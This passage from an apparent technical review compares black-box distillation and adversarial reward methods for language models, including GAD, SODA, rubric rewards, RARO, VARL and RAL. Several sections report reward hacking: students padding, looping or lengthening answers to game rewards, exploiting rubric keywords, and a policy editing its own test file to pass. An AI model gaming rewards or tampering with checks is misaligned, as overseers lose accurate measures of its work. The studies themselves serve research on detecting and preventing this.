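| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

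GAD modestly beat fine-tuning for every student, by 0.5 to 1.6 points in domain and 1.1 to 1.9 points on the other sets. If GPT-4o gives its own answer an 8 out of ten, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's rise from 49.2 to 50.8 amounts to about half a mark. Outside the training domain, fine-tuning did little for the Qwen students and slightly lowered the largest one's score.

Human judges gave the same ranking. They compared three GAD students with the original models and with fine-tuned versions of them. In nearly every match-up, they preferred the GAD student in more than half of the comparisons and the other model in fewer than 30%. GAD also beat fine-tuning in seven of eight tests with an open Qwen model as the teacher and the two Llama models as students. The usual token-by-token matching cannot be used here, even though the teacher's probabilities are available, because Qwen and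 Llama divide text into tokens differently.

The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, but it scored lower. Chi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning copies local phrasing, while GAD picks up the teacher's overall style. They also ran a toy experiment in which the teacher's outputs formed several clusters and the student could represent only one. Fine-tuning spread the student across all the clusters and the gaps between them, while adversarial training concentrated it on one cluster it could reproduce. A small student that cannot copy everything a large teacher does may therefore do better by copying part of it well.

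Both the student and the discriminator benefited from a warm-up. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, skipping the student's warm-up lowered the in-domain score from 50.8 to 49.7, as the discriminator could too easily tell the student's text from the teacher's at the start. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up left it too weak to give useful feedback, and the score fell to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning.

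The choice of loss made a similar difference. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with cross-entropy cut the in-domain score from 48.9 to 47.9 and the average on the other sets from 47.9 to 46.4, almost back to the fine-tuned level. Chi and colleagues say the Bradley–Terry loss makes training more stable. This may be because it only compares answers to the same prompt, while cross-entropy makes the discriminator apply one threshold to every prompt. Pairing the same student with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator also lowered its in-domain score, to 47.8.

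### How close the largest student came to its teacher

Chi and colleagues describe the 14-billion-parameter student as comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on the in-domain test, where the student scored 52.1 and the teacher 51.7. The student also scored higher than the teacher on each of the other three sets. But their scores were already close before distillation, when the student scored 50.0 in domain and 49.5 on the other sets, where the teacher scored 49.8. Because the tests barely separated the two models to begin with, they can't show that distillation closed the gap between them.

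The way Chi and colleagues chose the final model also favours the student. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, then picked the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. They don't say what length was acceptable or describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the checkpoint. The best of about thirty noisy scores will usually overstate a model's quality. The fine-tuned students had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is less affected. The teacher had only one version to score, so the student's 0.4-point lead over it could easily come from the selection.

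The student's longer answers may also have helped it, because GPT-4o's grading instructions list level of detail as a criterion. Its in-domain answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the same student before distillation, so the student clearly differs from its teacher in length. The human judges never compared the student with GPT-5-Chat. The evidence supports the narrower claim that GPT-4o judged the selected student's answers to everyday prompts to be about as good as the teacher's.

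### Copying Gemini's style of reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested imitation more directly, using a set of problems with reasoning by both Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. They trained a discriminator for 1,000 steps to tell the two models' reasoning apart, then trained it jointly with a policy for another 3,000. The policy worked on other mathematics problems in the three-slice setup, without a final-answer reward. It had no access to Gemini's text, so it could learn Gemini's style only through the discriminator's scores.

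Ten experts (three undergraduates and seven PhD students) studied examples of both styles, then tried to tell 200 generated slices from the corresponding Gemini slices shown beside them. They were right 82.3% of the time before the model's training and 55.9% after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that a discriminator can transfer a style to a student that hasn't read the original. But the resemblance may be narrower than it looks from the figures. The experts had learned to tell Gemini from DeepSeek, so a policy would have become harder for them to spot even if it had merely dropped DeepSeek's habits.

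The experiment doesn't show whether the policy reasoned any better, because Liu and colleagues don't report its accuracy on any benchmark. Song and Zheng cite earlier work showing that a model can closely imitate a teacher's answer style while being much less competent.

### One batch of the student's own answers

GAD generates and scores new student answers throughout training. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) questioned whether that is necessary. They collect one answer per prompt from the untrained student, pair it with the teacher's, and keep these pairs fixed. After a brief warm-up by fine-tuning, they train the student to prefer the teacher's answer in each pair using Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

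With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and four of the students that Chi and colleagues used, SODA beat GAD in 14 of 16 tests, tied in one and lost one, with an average gain of 0.9 points. SODA took about 4 hours to train on eight H100s, compared with 40 for GAD. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, so small margins could reflect differences in how the two teams ran the judge, though such differences are much less likely to explain the shorter training time.

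The negative examples had to come from the student. Answers from a different model family reduced a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 49.2 to 48.0, and deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini reduced it to 47.7. But replacing the fixed answers with new ones partway through training also made results worse. Chen and colleagues argue that an improving student's answers are no longer reliably worse than the teacher's, so the pairs become less informative. GAD's discriminator learns throughout training to rank the teacher's answer first, even when the student's is better. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps older student answers in the discriminator's training data while the student continues to learn from new ones.

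SODA relies on a wide gap in ability between teacher and student. Chen and colleagues expect the method to become less reliable for students of around 72 billion parameters or more, whose answers before distillation may sometimes match the teacher's.

### Verbal scores from the teacher

A teacher that returns only text can still grade a student's reasoning. In *OVD*, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) have the teacher score it from 0 to 9, either step by step or as a whole. If a score falls below a threshold, text from the teacher replaces the student's attempt. GRPO then trains the student on its accepted attempts and the teacher's replacements. As the student improves, more of its attempts pass and less of the training text comes from the teacher.

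The verbal score mainly decides which attempts enter training. The reward comes from comparing each attempt with a reference answer, by exact match in mathematics and by word overlap for questions answered by web search. The method therefore suits tasks with known answers. It also saves memory by not matching the teacher's token probabilities, which can require storing about 160 gigabytes of the teacher's output for a batch of 32 long answers.

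Xiong and colleagues report gains of up to 12.9 percentage points in average accuracy on web questions. On mathematics, the gain reached 25.7 points after training on a single problem. Such a large gain from one problem suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the student already had. They give QwQ-32B, an open model that developers can run themselves, as an example of a mathematics teacher. With a commercial teacher, every attempt would add a charge, whereas GAD and SODA reuse stored answers.

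### Rubrics drawn from the teacher's answers

A single score does not show what an answer lacks. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with a list of yes/no criteria. For each prompt, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. The teacher then reads all twelve and writes 4 to 12 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5, that describe what the teacher's answers do well and the student's tend to miss. In a separate call, the teacher checks each student answer against the criteria without seeing the teacher's answers or being told who wrote the answer it is checking.

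reward = total weight of the criteria passed / total weight of all criteria

One problem asks when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. The first three terms equal n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even, so the whole expression is odd and never divisible by 2024. One student answer factored the terms correctly but didn't prove that their product is always even. It passed criteria worth 17 of 22 points and earned 0.77. Another answer made up a derivation, guessed 337 and earned 0.23. A judge giving one overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55. Hong and colleagues emphasise the wider margin between the criteria-based scores, but GRPO rescales scores within each group, so it helps mainly by making the ranking less vulnerable to noise.

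They used GPT-5.2 as the teacher and compared several rewards on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that answered without extended reasoning. Unlike Xiong and colleagues, they used the verbal score directly as the reward.

| Reward | AIME 2024 (%) | HMMT November 2025 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 24.2 | 7.1 | 35.7 |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5 | 14.1 | 36.0 |
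| Verbal score | 61.6 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| One overall grade from the teacher | 62.5 | 38.8 | 36.3 |
| Rubric | 65.0 | 41.7 | 36.5 |
| Teacher itself | 80.8 | 57.5 | 78.7 |

All three rewards based on the teacher's judgment raised scores on the two mathematics competitions far more than GAD did. Hong and colleagues suggest that the untrained student was so unlike the teacher that the discriminator could easily tell them apart, so its scores gave little information about which student answers were better. Chi and colleagues saw the same imbalance when they skipped the student's warm-up.

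The rubric's own contribution is smaller, as it beat a single overall grade by 2.5 points on AIME 2024, less than one problem is worth. When allowed to reason at length, the same student scored 70.4% on that test before any training, so much of the 41-point gain may have come from recovering ability it already had. With long reasoning allowed, the rubric added 5.0 points and GAD added 0.2. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, no reward added as much as one point. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a student sometimes does already, and it may rarely supply missing facts.

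The number of teacher answers mattered more than anything else Hong and colleagues varied. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 65.0% with four teacher answers to 47.1% with one, well below the 60.8% from rubrics written without seeing any answers. A rubric built on one solution can require that solution's method and penalise other valid ones.

Hong and colleagues also compared the rubric with token-by-token distillation, using an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. The rubric averaged 45.9% across four mathematics tests without using the teacher's token probabilities. Standard distillation, which does use them, averaged 32.8%, and plain fine-tuning averaged 17.3%.

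Part of the reason is that the rubric tracks correctness better than the teacher's likelihood does. Hong and colleagues measured how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one, where chance is 0.5. On answers from students trained with rubrics, the rubric scored 0.90 and the teacher's likelihood 0.35, meaning that the teacher tended to assign higher probability to wrong answers. The paper emphasizes this contrast, but the gap was smaller for the untrained student, at 0.86 against 0.66. The teacher's likelihood measures how closely an answer resembles the teacher's own, and it became a worse guide to correctness as the student found its own ways of solving problems.

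The student sometimes exploited the rubrics too, earning high marks through formatting tricks or keywords in under 2% of attempts, mostly early in training. Hong and colleagues say that a heavily weighted check on whether the final answer is correct limits this problem. But their printed instructions require only that the answer address the question in the specified form, and they forbid matching it to the teacher's. In the divisibility example, the invented solution earned its 5 points for producing an explicit final answer.

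Which method to use depends largely on the task and on what it costs to query the teacher. For everyday chat, where the student already writes passable answers, stored teacher text is enough for GAD or for SODA, which takes much less compute. Verbal scores suit problems with known answers when developers can run the teacher themselves. Rubrics did best on hard mathematics, at an estimated cost of $1,500 in API calls for a full run, but they require a student that already has some ability. When Hong and colleagues tried a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that began at 6.7% on AIME 2024, the rubric raised it only to 10.0%, and verbal scores and GAD raised it by less than a percentage point.

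## What a teacher-matching reward measures and how it breaks down

The score from a discriminator like GAD's has no obvious unit, but under ideal conditions it has an exact meaning. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues derived that meaning for the Bradley–Terry loss in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. Their result explains much of what goes wrong when the score is used as a reward.

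### The ideal score is a log ratio

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time, and the student writes A 20% of the time. The discriminator trains on pairs with one answer from each model. In 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), the teacher wrote A and the student wrote B. In 4% (0.2 × 0.2), the teacher wrote B and the student wrote A. The remaining pairs contain the same answer twice and don't affect the scores. So when a pair contains both answers, the odds are 16 to 1 that A is the teacher's. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by the logarithm of those odds, log 16 ≈ 2.77.

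The general case works the same way. Let τ(y) be the teacher's probability of writing answer y, π(y) the student's, and d the score of A minus the score of B. The part of the average loss that involves A and B is

τ(A) π(B) × [ −log σ(d) ] + τ(B) π(A) × [ −log σ(−d) ]

Setting its derivative to zero gives

d = log( τ(A)/π(A) ) − log( τ(B)/π(B) )

A single formula satisfies this condition for every pair of answers at once:

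D(y) = log( τ(y)/π(y) ) + c

The constant c depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. An answer scores well if the teacher writes it more often than the student does.

Averaging the score over the student's own answers gives

average D = sum over y of π(y) log( τ(y)/π(y) ) + c = −KL(student ‖ teacher) + c

KL divergence is not symmetric, and this version, which averages over the student's answers rather than the teacher's, is called reverse KL. It is 0.83 in the example and would be zero if the two models wrote A equally often. Maximizing the average score therefore minimizes reverse KL, provided that the discriminator is updated as the student changes. The formula for D contains π, so a given set of scores is right only for the student that produced the training pairs. A small update to the student using those scores reduces reverse KL, but the scores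 are then out of date.

Reverse KL penalizes a student heavily for writing things the teacher would not, but only lightly for leaving out things the teacher would write. This fits the toy experiment in which adversarial training settled on one of the teacher's clusters. Real training follows the theory only approximately, because the proof assumes a discriminator that can represent any score and has reached its optimum. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts.

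### Teacher errors earn reward

The formula contains no term for truth, so A scores 2.77 higher than B even if A is the false claim that every multiple of 4 is a wise number and B is the correct statement. A student that matched this teacher perfectly would make the false claim 80% of the time.

How often a teacher-matching reward favors a wrong solution depends on the teacher and the task. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared right and wrong solutions to the same problems, using teachers with visible probabilities. On some tasks, the wrong solution got the better distillation score more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced that rate by only a few percentage points, and larger teachers were occasionally worse.

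Song and Zheng note from earlier theoretical work that a teacher more accurate than the student can still make the student worse for a while. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time, using one method in 59% of its answers and a second sound method in 1%. The student is right 50% of the time, using the first method in 10% of its answers and the second in 40%. If one update moves the student's log-probabilities a tenth of the way toward the teacher's, the student's accuracy falls to about 45%, because the update suppresses the second method faster than it builds up the first.

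In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tested for what they call teacher hacking, in which a student keeps getting closer to its teacher while moving away from what the teacher was meant to represent. Measuring this requires a known right answer, so they used a 3-billion-parameter model as an oracle whose behaviour counted as correct by definition. They fine-tuned a smaller teacher and a student on a limited set of the oracle's answers, then distilled the teacher into the student for 50 passes through the data. On held-out prompts, they tracked the student's distance from the teacher, which training reduces, and its distance from the oracle, which developers normally cannot measure.

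When the student trained on a fixed set of teacher answers, its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the distance from the teacher on held-out prompts would also stop falling. The problem did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote new answers during training, or when training lasted only one to three passes. With a fixed number of stored answers, using fewer prompts made it worse. Adding more answers for the same prompts reduced it.

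Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign of teacher hacking that doesn't require an oracle. When students trained on new answers, their distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on a log-log plot, and teacher hacking coincided with departures from that line. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and were tested on summarization, translation and instruction following, so the safe number of passes may differ for today's students, though GAD's three passes are within the range the study found harmless.

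### Fading scores and frozen scores

As the student's distribution approaches the teacher's, the ratio τ(y)/π(y) approaches 1 for every answer and the scores converge. In the two-answer example, if the discriminator is kept up to date, the gap between the two scores shrinks to zero, then changes sign if the student overshoots. The gap doesn't change if the discriminator is frozen.

| Student writes A | Gap (A minus B), updated discriminator | Gap, frozen discriminator |
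|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 80% (same as teacher) | 0 | 2.77 |
| 90% | −0.81 | 2.77 |

GRPO scales up small gaps between scores, so a fading signal would make training noisier rather than stop it. The students in published GAD runs were probably far from the point where the signal fades. In Ma and colleagues' rerun of GAD, the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's new one in 89% of comparisons on average, whereas a perfect student would lower this to 50%. Cui, Zhu and colleagues did find groups with nearly equal scores in GAD, but the share of such groups stayed about the same throughout training, so they aren't evidence that the student had caught up with the teacher.

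Freezing the discriminator causes more serious trouble. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers for one pass, then trained a discriminator for two passes on that student's output. They froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps the student was hacking the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, roughly four times the teacher's average length, that bore little resemblance to the teacher's. The co-trained version remained stable for thousands of steps. (It can still drift a little, since the largest GAD student also ended up wordier than its teacher.)

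The table shows why even a perfect frozen score would fail. It favours A by 2.77 however often the student writes A, so the best response is to write nothing else. GRPO's KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. If β is the weight of the penalty and q is the student that the discriminator trained on, and if the penalty also holds the policy near q, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

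q(y) × ( τ(y)/q(y) )^(1/β)

With β = 1, the student would match the teacher exactly. With β = 0.5, it would write A 98.5% of the time, and Ma and colleagues used β = 0.001. GRPO rescales rewards, so these figures don't apply exactly, but a frozen score still exaggerates whatever distinguished the teacher from the early student. If the teacher's answers were slightly more detailed, the student keeps being rewarded for detail long after it has matched them.

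Song and Zheng describe G-OPD, a method that deliberately uses the same effect by scaling up the ratio to make a student outperform its teacher. Moderate scaling can help on mathematics and code, but too much lowers performance and lengthens answers.

A real discriminator is also limited by the texts it learned from. Chi and colleagues' discriminator probably saw few or no 1,300-token answers from the early student, so its scores for such answers are extrapolations that training did not correct. In co-training, overlong answers become negative examples as soon as the student starts to write them.

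### Keeping old student answers

A discriminator that trains only on the latest answers has the opposite weakness. Suppose an update shifts a student's mistakes from invented answers to unhelpful refusals. The next batches then contain hardly any invented answers, so further training can change the scores the discriminator gives them. The student may go back to inventing answers before the discriminator relearns to give them low scores.

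Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons and draw half of every discriminator batch from it. Each comparison contains a prompt, a teacher answer and a student answer. The batch size stays the same, so training the discriminator takes no more compute. GRPO still updates the student only on new answers.

The pool also makes the scores change less when the student changes suddenly. In the two-answer example, suppose the student recently wrote A half the time but now writes it 20% of the time. If half the batch comes from the pool, A makes up 35% of the student answers that the discriminator trains on and B makes up 65%. The odds that A is the teacher's become (0.8 × 0.65)/(0.2 × 0.35), or about 7.4 to 1, and the gap falls from 2.77 to 2.01.

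With only two answers, this change would have no effect on the student, because GRPO ignores the size of the gap between their scores. The pool matters only when it changes the order or relative spacing of several scores. To see whether it does, Ma and colleagues used the final discriminators from a GAD run and a pooled run to score the same groups of eight answers. The average rank correlation was 0.80, so the rankings were similar but not identical.

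They compared the methods on two students, three judge models and four sets of chat prompts. Averaged over the prompt sets, the pool beat standard GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and judge. It scored higher in all 24 individual comparisons, though these are not independent because they share prompts. Three training runs for each student also make it less likely that the gain was luck.

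The evidence that the gain comes from remembering old faults is weaker. In one run, Ma and colleagues tested the discriminator before each of 748 updates. It did worse than chance at recognizing the teacher's answer six times with standard GAD and once with the pool. Six is under 1% of the tests, and the two discriminators were judging different students. The pool also holds answers from only about the last 16 updates, so it would no longer contain a fault that disappeared 50 updates ago. Smoother scores from one update to the next may explain the improvement just as well as a longer memory.

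### When the teacher's probabilities are the reward

With access to the teacher's probabilities, developers don't need a discriminator to estimate the log ratio. They can calculate a reward for each token the student writes:

log( teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token )

A token with a probability of 0.02 under the teacher and 0.50 under the student gets a reward of −3.22. An answer's token rewards add up to log( τ(y)/π(y) ), which an ideal discriminator would also return, and this sum is always up to date. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have used this kind of on-policy distillation.

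This removes the discriminator's errors, but training can still collapse. The teacher calculates each probability given everything the student has written so far, including text the teacher would never write. Song and Zheng explain that the usual update also treats that earlier text as fixed, so it doesn't penalize a token for leading the student into a bad context.

A student can exploit both weaknesses by repeating itself. Once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, any good language model will predict it again. The student may get low scores on a few tokens when it starts a loop, but after that the penalty almost vanishes. Yu and colleagues found that 16 repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When they had the teacher continue a repetitive passage written by the student, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases. During training, the share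 of answers with such loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One mathematics answer contained the sentence "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

Tiapkin and colleagues found no teacher hacking when students trained on text they had just generated, but given the 2026 results, on-policy training is evidently not a general safeguard. Their students had first learned from the oracle's answers and did tasks such as summarization, while the 2026 studies often start from base models that write thousands of tokens.

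*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful run with a collapsed one. This team is separate from PRIME's and from the one that studied score spacing in GAD. In the successful run, a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. In the collapsed run, Qwen3-4B taught the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the 8,192-token limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers reached the limit only 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive.

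The cause was visible in the students' answers before training. Cui, Yan and colleagues sorted these answers into ten groups by average reward. Higher-reward groups contained more correct answers in the successful pairing, but in the other they contained longer and more repetitive answers, almost none of them correct. The failure did not show in the training loss, which looked equally good in both runs.

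Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. The collapsed student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so it would not count under the narrow definition, which requires a policy to end up worse than it started. But the student did much worse than it could have. Excluding answers that hit the length limit from the update raised average accuracy on four tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed. Starting from a fine-tuned student that rarely wrote answers that long raised it to 16.4%.

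Repetition is one way to exploit length. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two others that are more general. Both arise when training averages the token rewards over an answer.

- **Padding.** If 100 tokens of bad reasoning have a total reward of −50, their average is −0.5. Adding 900 filler tokens with a reward near zero brings the average up to −0.05.
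- **Stopping early.** If a routine opening averages +0.1 per token and the reasoning after it would average −0.2, the student scores best by ending the answer after the opening.

Neither pattern depends on a flaw in the teacher's knowledge. Wang and colleagues observed both, in different pairs of models, and the average reward rose while accuracy fell. They limited the damage by capping extreme token rewards, or by replacing each reward x with log(1 + |x|) and keeping its sign, which shrinks −10 to −2.4. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the logarithm raised a base student's average on seven benchmarks from 28.1% to 30.4%. With a stronger 4-billion-parameter teacher, the logarithm made almost no difference, but capping raised the average from 26.7% to 28.1%.

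The stronger teacher was therefore worse for this student. Wang and colleagues trace this to the difference in average token reward between correct and incorrect answers. For the stronger teacher the difference was negative, meaning that incorrect answers received more reward per token than correct ones. Before training, developers can measure this difference on any problems with known answers.

Yu and colleagues instead concentrate training on tokens where the student's and teacher's predictions differ. They limit the penalty on tokens the student overuses and directly raise the probability of tokens the teacher favours but the student almost never writes. On one pair of models, this increased average accuracy from 6.9% to 20.2% and cut average answer length from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

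### Mismatched stop tokens

Runaway answers can come from mismatched stop tokens as well as from reward hacking. A language model ends its answer by writing a stop token, and a base model often uses a different one from the chat model built from it. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this mismatch when a base student learns from a chat teacher.

When the student finishes its answer, it writes its usual stop token. The teacher may also assign a high probability to stopping there, but with a different stop token, so it gives the student's token a low probability and the reward is strongly negative. Training therefore teaches the student not to stop. The student can't easily learn the teacher's stop token, because it would sample that token only about once in 100 billion tries. In the Qwen3 experiment, the student's probability of using its own stop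 token at the end of an answer fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Many answers reached the right result early and then ran on to the length limit.

This is an implementation fault, because the reward treats two tokens with the same meaning as different actions. Setting the text generator to accept both tokens made no difference, since the reward stayed the same. Adding the two tokens' probabilities and treating them as a single "stop" action greatly reduced the problem in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The Gemma models' configuration files list the same stop tokens, so comparing those files would have missed the mismatch. Yang and colleagues found it by checking the probability each model gave to each token at the end of an answer.

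Their Qwen3 experiment used the same two models as the collapsed run of Cui, Yan and colleagues, so mismatched stop tokens may have caused part of that collapse. An answer that reaches the length limit contains no stop token and so is not penalized, which could also help explain why overlong answers received high rewards before training.

Stop tokens can't explain all the failures. The student that padded its answers in Wang and colleagues' study was a chat model from the same family as its teacher, so both should already have ended their answers the same way. Repetition also affected KL divergence in controlled passages, where the stopping point did not depend on the student. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model, answers grew late in training until almost all of them reached the limit, even with the stop tokens merged. The researchers could not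 identify the cause.

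## Learning from human examples

Human-written text can replace a teacher model's answers. A discriminator trained to tell human poems, bug fixes or grant abstracts apart from a policy's attempts can supply a reward for tasks that have no scoring rule.

People usually publish their answers without the reasoning behind them. Fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model to answer immediately, whereas reinforcement learning lets it reason first and strengthens whatever reasoning leads to high-scoring answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers. Fine-tuning on the correct products gave 0.5% accuracy on new problems, while reinforcement learning with rewards from a discriminator trained on the same products gave 95%.

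In the three designs below, the discriminator receives the policy's answer without its reasoning. The references contain no reasoning, so including it would immediately reveal which answer came from the policy. Although the aim is to learn from people, several of the experiments use references produced by a model or a program.

### RARO: comparing two answers, with ties allowed

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduced RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). Its discriminator receives a question and two answers in random roles, one from the reference set and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then picks one or declares a tie. On mathematics the rewards are:

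discriminator reward = 1 for picking the reference, 0.55 for a tie, 0 for picking the policy's answer

policy reward = 1 if the discriminator picks the policy's answer, 0.6 for a tie, 0 if it picks the reference

The tie option matters most late in training. Once the policy's answers are as good as the references, a discriminator that must pick one can only choose at random, which makes the policy's reward random too. With these values, a random choice earns the discriminator 0.5 on average and a tie earns 0.55, so it maximizes its reward by declaring a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. In one run, about 70% of its verdicts were ties after 150 steps.

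In mathematics, the discriminator is instructed to pick the correct answer, but its reward depends on which answer is the reference. These goals agree when the policy's answer is wrong, and a tie is the best response when both answers are right, so the discriminator can earn its reward by checking the work. In one published example, the task is to make 24 from 20, 45, 10 and 23. The discriminator evaluates both expressions, gets 24 and 87, and picks the first.

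This method works best when answers are easy to check. On easily checked puzzles, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with references from GPT-5 scored 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for training on exact rewards and 40.7% for fine-tuning. On DeepMath, a set of harder problems where checking an answer often means solving the problem again, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 57.5%, compared with 66.2% for training on exact rewards. Cai and colleagues also trained policies on poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5, used as the judge, preferred the 7-billion-parameter policy's poem to the human one 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning.

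One model serves as both policy and discriminator, and half of the discriminator's comparisons come from a store of all earlier answers. In 1.5-billion-parameter runs on DeepMath, removing either the discriminator's reasoning or the store led to collapse. Without reasoning, the discriminator declared a tie every time, so every answer received a reward of 0.6 and GRPO had nothing to learn from. Accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 41.3% for the full design. Without the store, the policy cycled through tricks that the discriminator no longer detected. Rewards swung widely after about 300 steps, the discriminator again declared constant ties, and accuracy was 35.4%. On poetry, rewards oscillated even with every safeguard.

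Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with exact rewards. RARO also needed more steps, because the discriminator has to learn the task before its verdicts are useful.

### VARL: multiplying by an exact check

Many tasks have an exact check that covers only part of what people want. A patch can pass every unit test and still replace a programmer's whole function. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, address this with VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning):

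reward = C × D

The reward is C × D, where C is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the reference set. A failing patch earns 0 even if it looks human-written. A passing rewrite with D = 0.2 earns 0.2, and a passing small edit with D = 0.7 earns 0.7.

Using the probability D as the reward keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), would give the passing rewrite a reward of −1.39, so the policy would get a higher reward, 0, by failing the tests.

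Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks, with different inputs to the discriminator in each.

For bug fixing, the references were human patches to 22,000 Python programs. The discriminator received the problem, the buggy program and the proposed fix. The policy's accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the unit tests alone, but its edits stayed close in size to the human patches. The policy trained only on the tests rewrote programs from scratch, even though it was prompted not to.

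The references were popular stories from a Reddit writing forum, and the discriminator received a model's summary of each story. The share of generated stories that GPT-5.5 preferred to the human version rose from 2% to 22%. Training without the discriminator gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The reward multiplied another language model's preference by the discriminator's score for resemblance to human stories, so it included no exact test.

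In Countdown-Code, the policy must combine three or four numbers to reach a target and write the expression to a file. It also returns the file that tests the expression, so it can cheat by editing the test. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as training on a test the policy couldn't edit, and the policy cheated about 1% of the time. When trained on the editable test alone, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time, and a KL penalty toward the fine-tuned starting model didn't prevent it. A cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one, so a penalty based on token probabilities barely increases when the policy cheats.

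The references in this third task came from o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated too. Suppose 90% of the policy's passing answers cheat. An ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of both would return 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 for a cheating answer and 0.9 for an honest one, so honesty pays nine times as much. If the policy cheated at the references' own rate of 10%, both kinds would score 0.5 and the pressure would vanish. The protection therefore comes from the references being mostly honest. (The policy ended well below 10%, perhaps because it cheated too rarely for GRPO to reinforce it.)

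Adding the two terms instead of multiplying them would weaken this protection. Under C + D, an answer that passes the checker by cheating gets a reward of at least 1, and an honest answer that fails gets at most 1. The sum worked about as well as the product on bug fixing but clearly worse on Countdown-Code.

Four measures keep VARL's training stable. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. It learns only from policy answers that pass the check, since its score has no effect on answers that fail. Half of its policy examples are recent, and the rest are a random sample from the whole run. It also skips updates while its accuracy on the latest answers is above 80%, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy.

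### RAL: the discriminator's probability alone

RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning), which Bou and colleagues developed at Edison Scientific, removes the check on correctness:

reward = V × D

V is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. The discriminator is a separate language model, often much larger than the policy. It receives the prompt and one answer, and must reply with A for a reference or B for a generated answer. D is again the probability that the answer is a reference, here the probability the discriminator assigns to A.

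As in VARL, the discriminator skips updates when its recent accuracy is too high (above 75% or 90%, depending on the task), but it must update after a set number of skips. RAL also keeps GRPO's KL penalty. The hardest experiment adds a store of past answers and a second copy of the discriminator, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. This copy computes the rewards, which smooths out sudden changes.

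Bou and colleagues first used three tasks with known answers and kept the exact checks for evaluation only. The third task is to find a molecule's chemical formula from its structure, written in a text notation called SMILES.

| Task | Policy size | Discriminator of the same size | Larger discriminator | Exact reward | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, accuracy (%) | 0.6B | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) | 93.8 | 0.5 |
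| Countdown-Code, average reward (out of 100) | 1.7B | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 | 44.9 |
| Chemical formula, accuracy (%) | 8B | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) | 67.9 | 94.5 |

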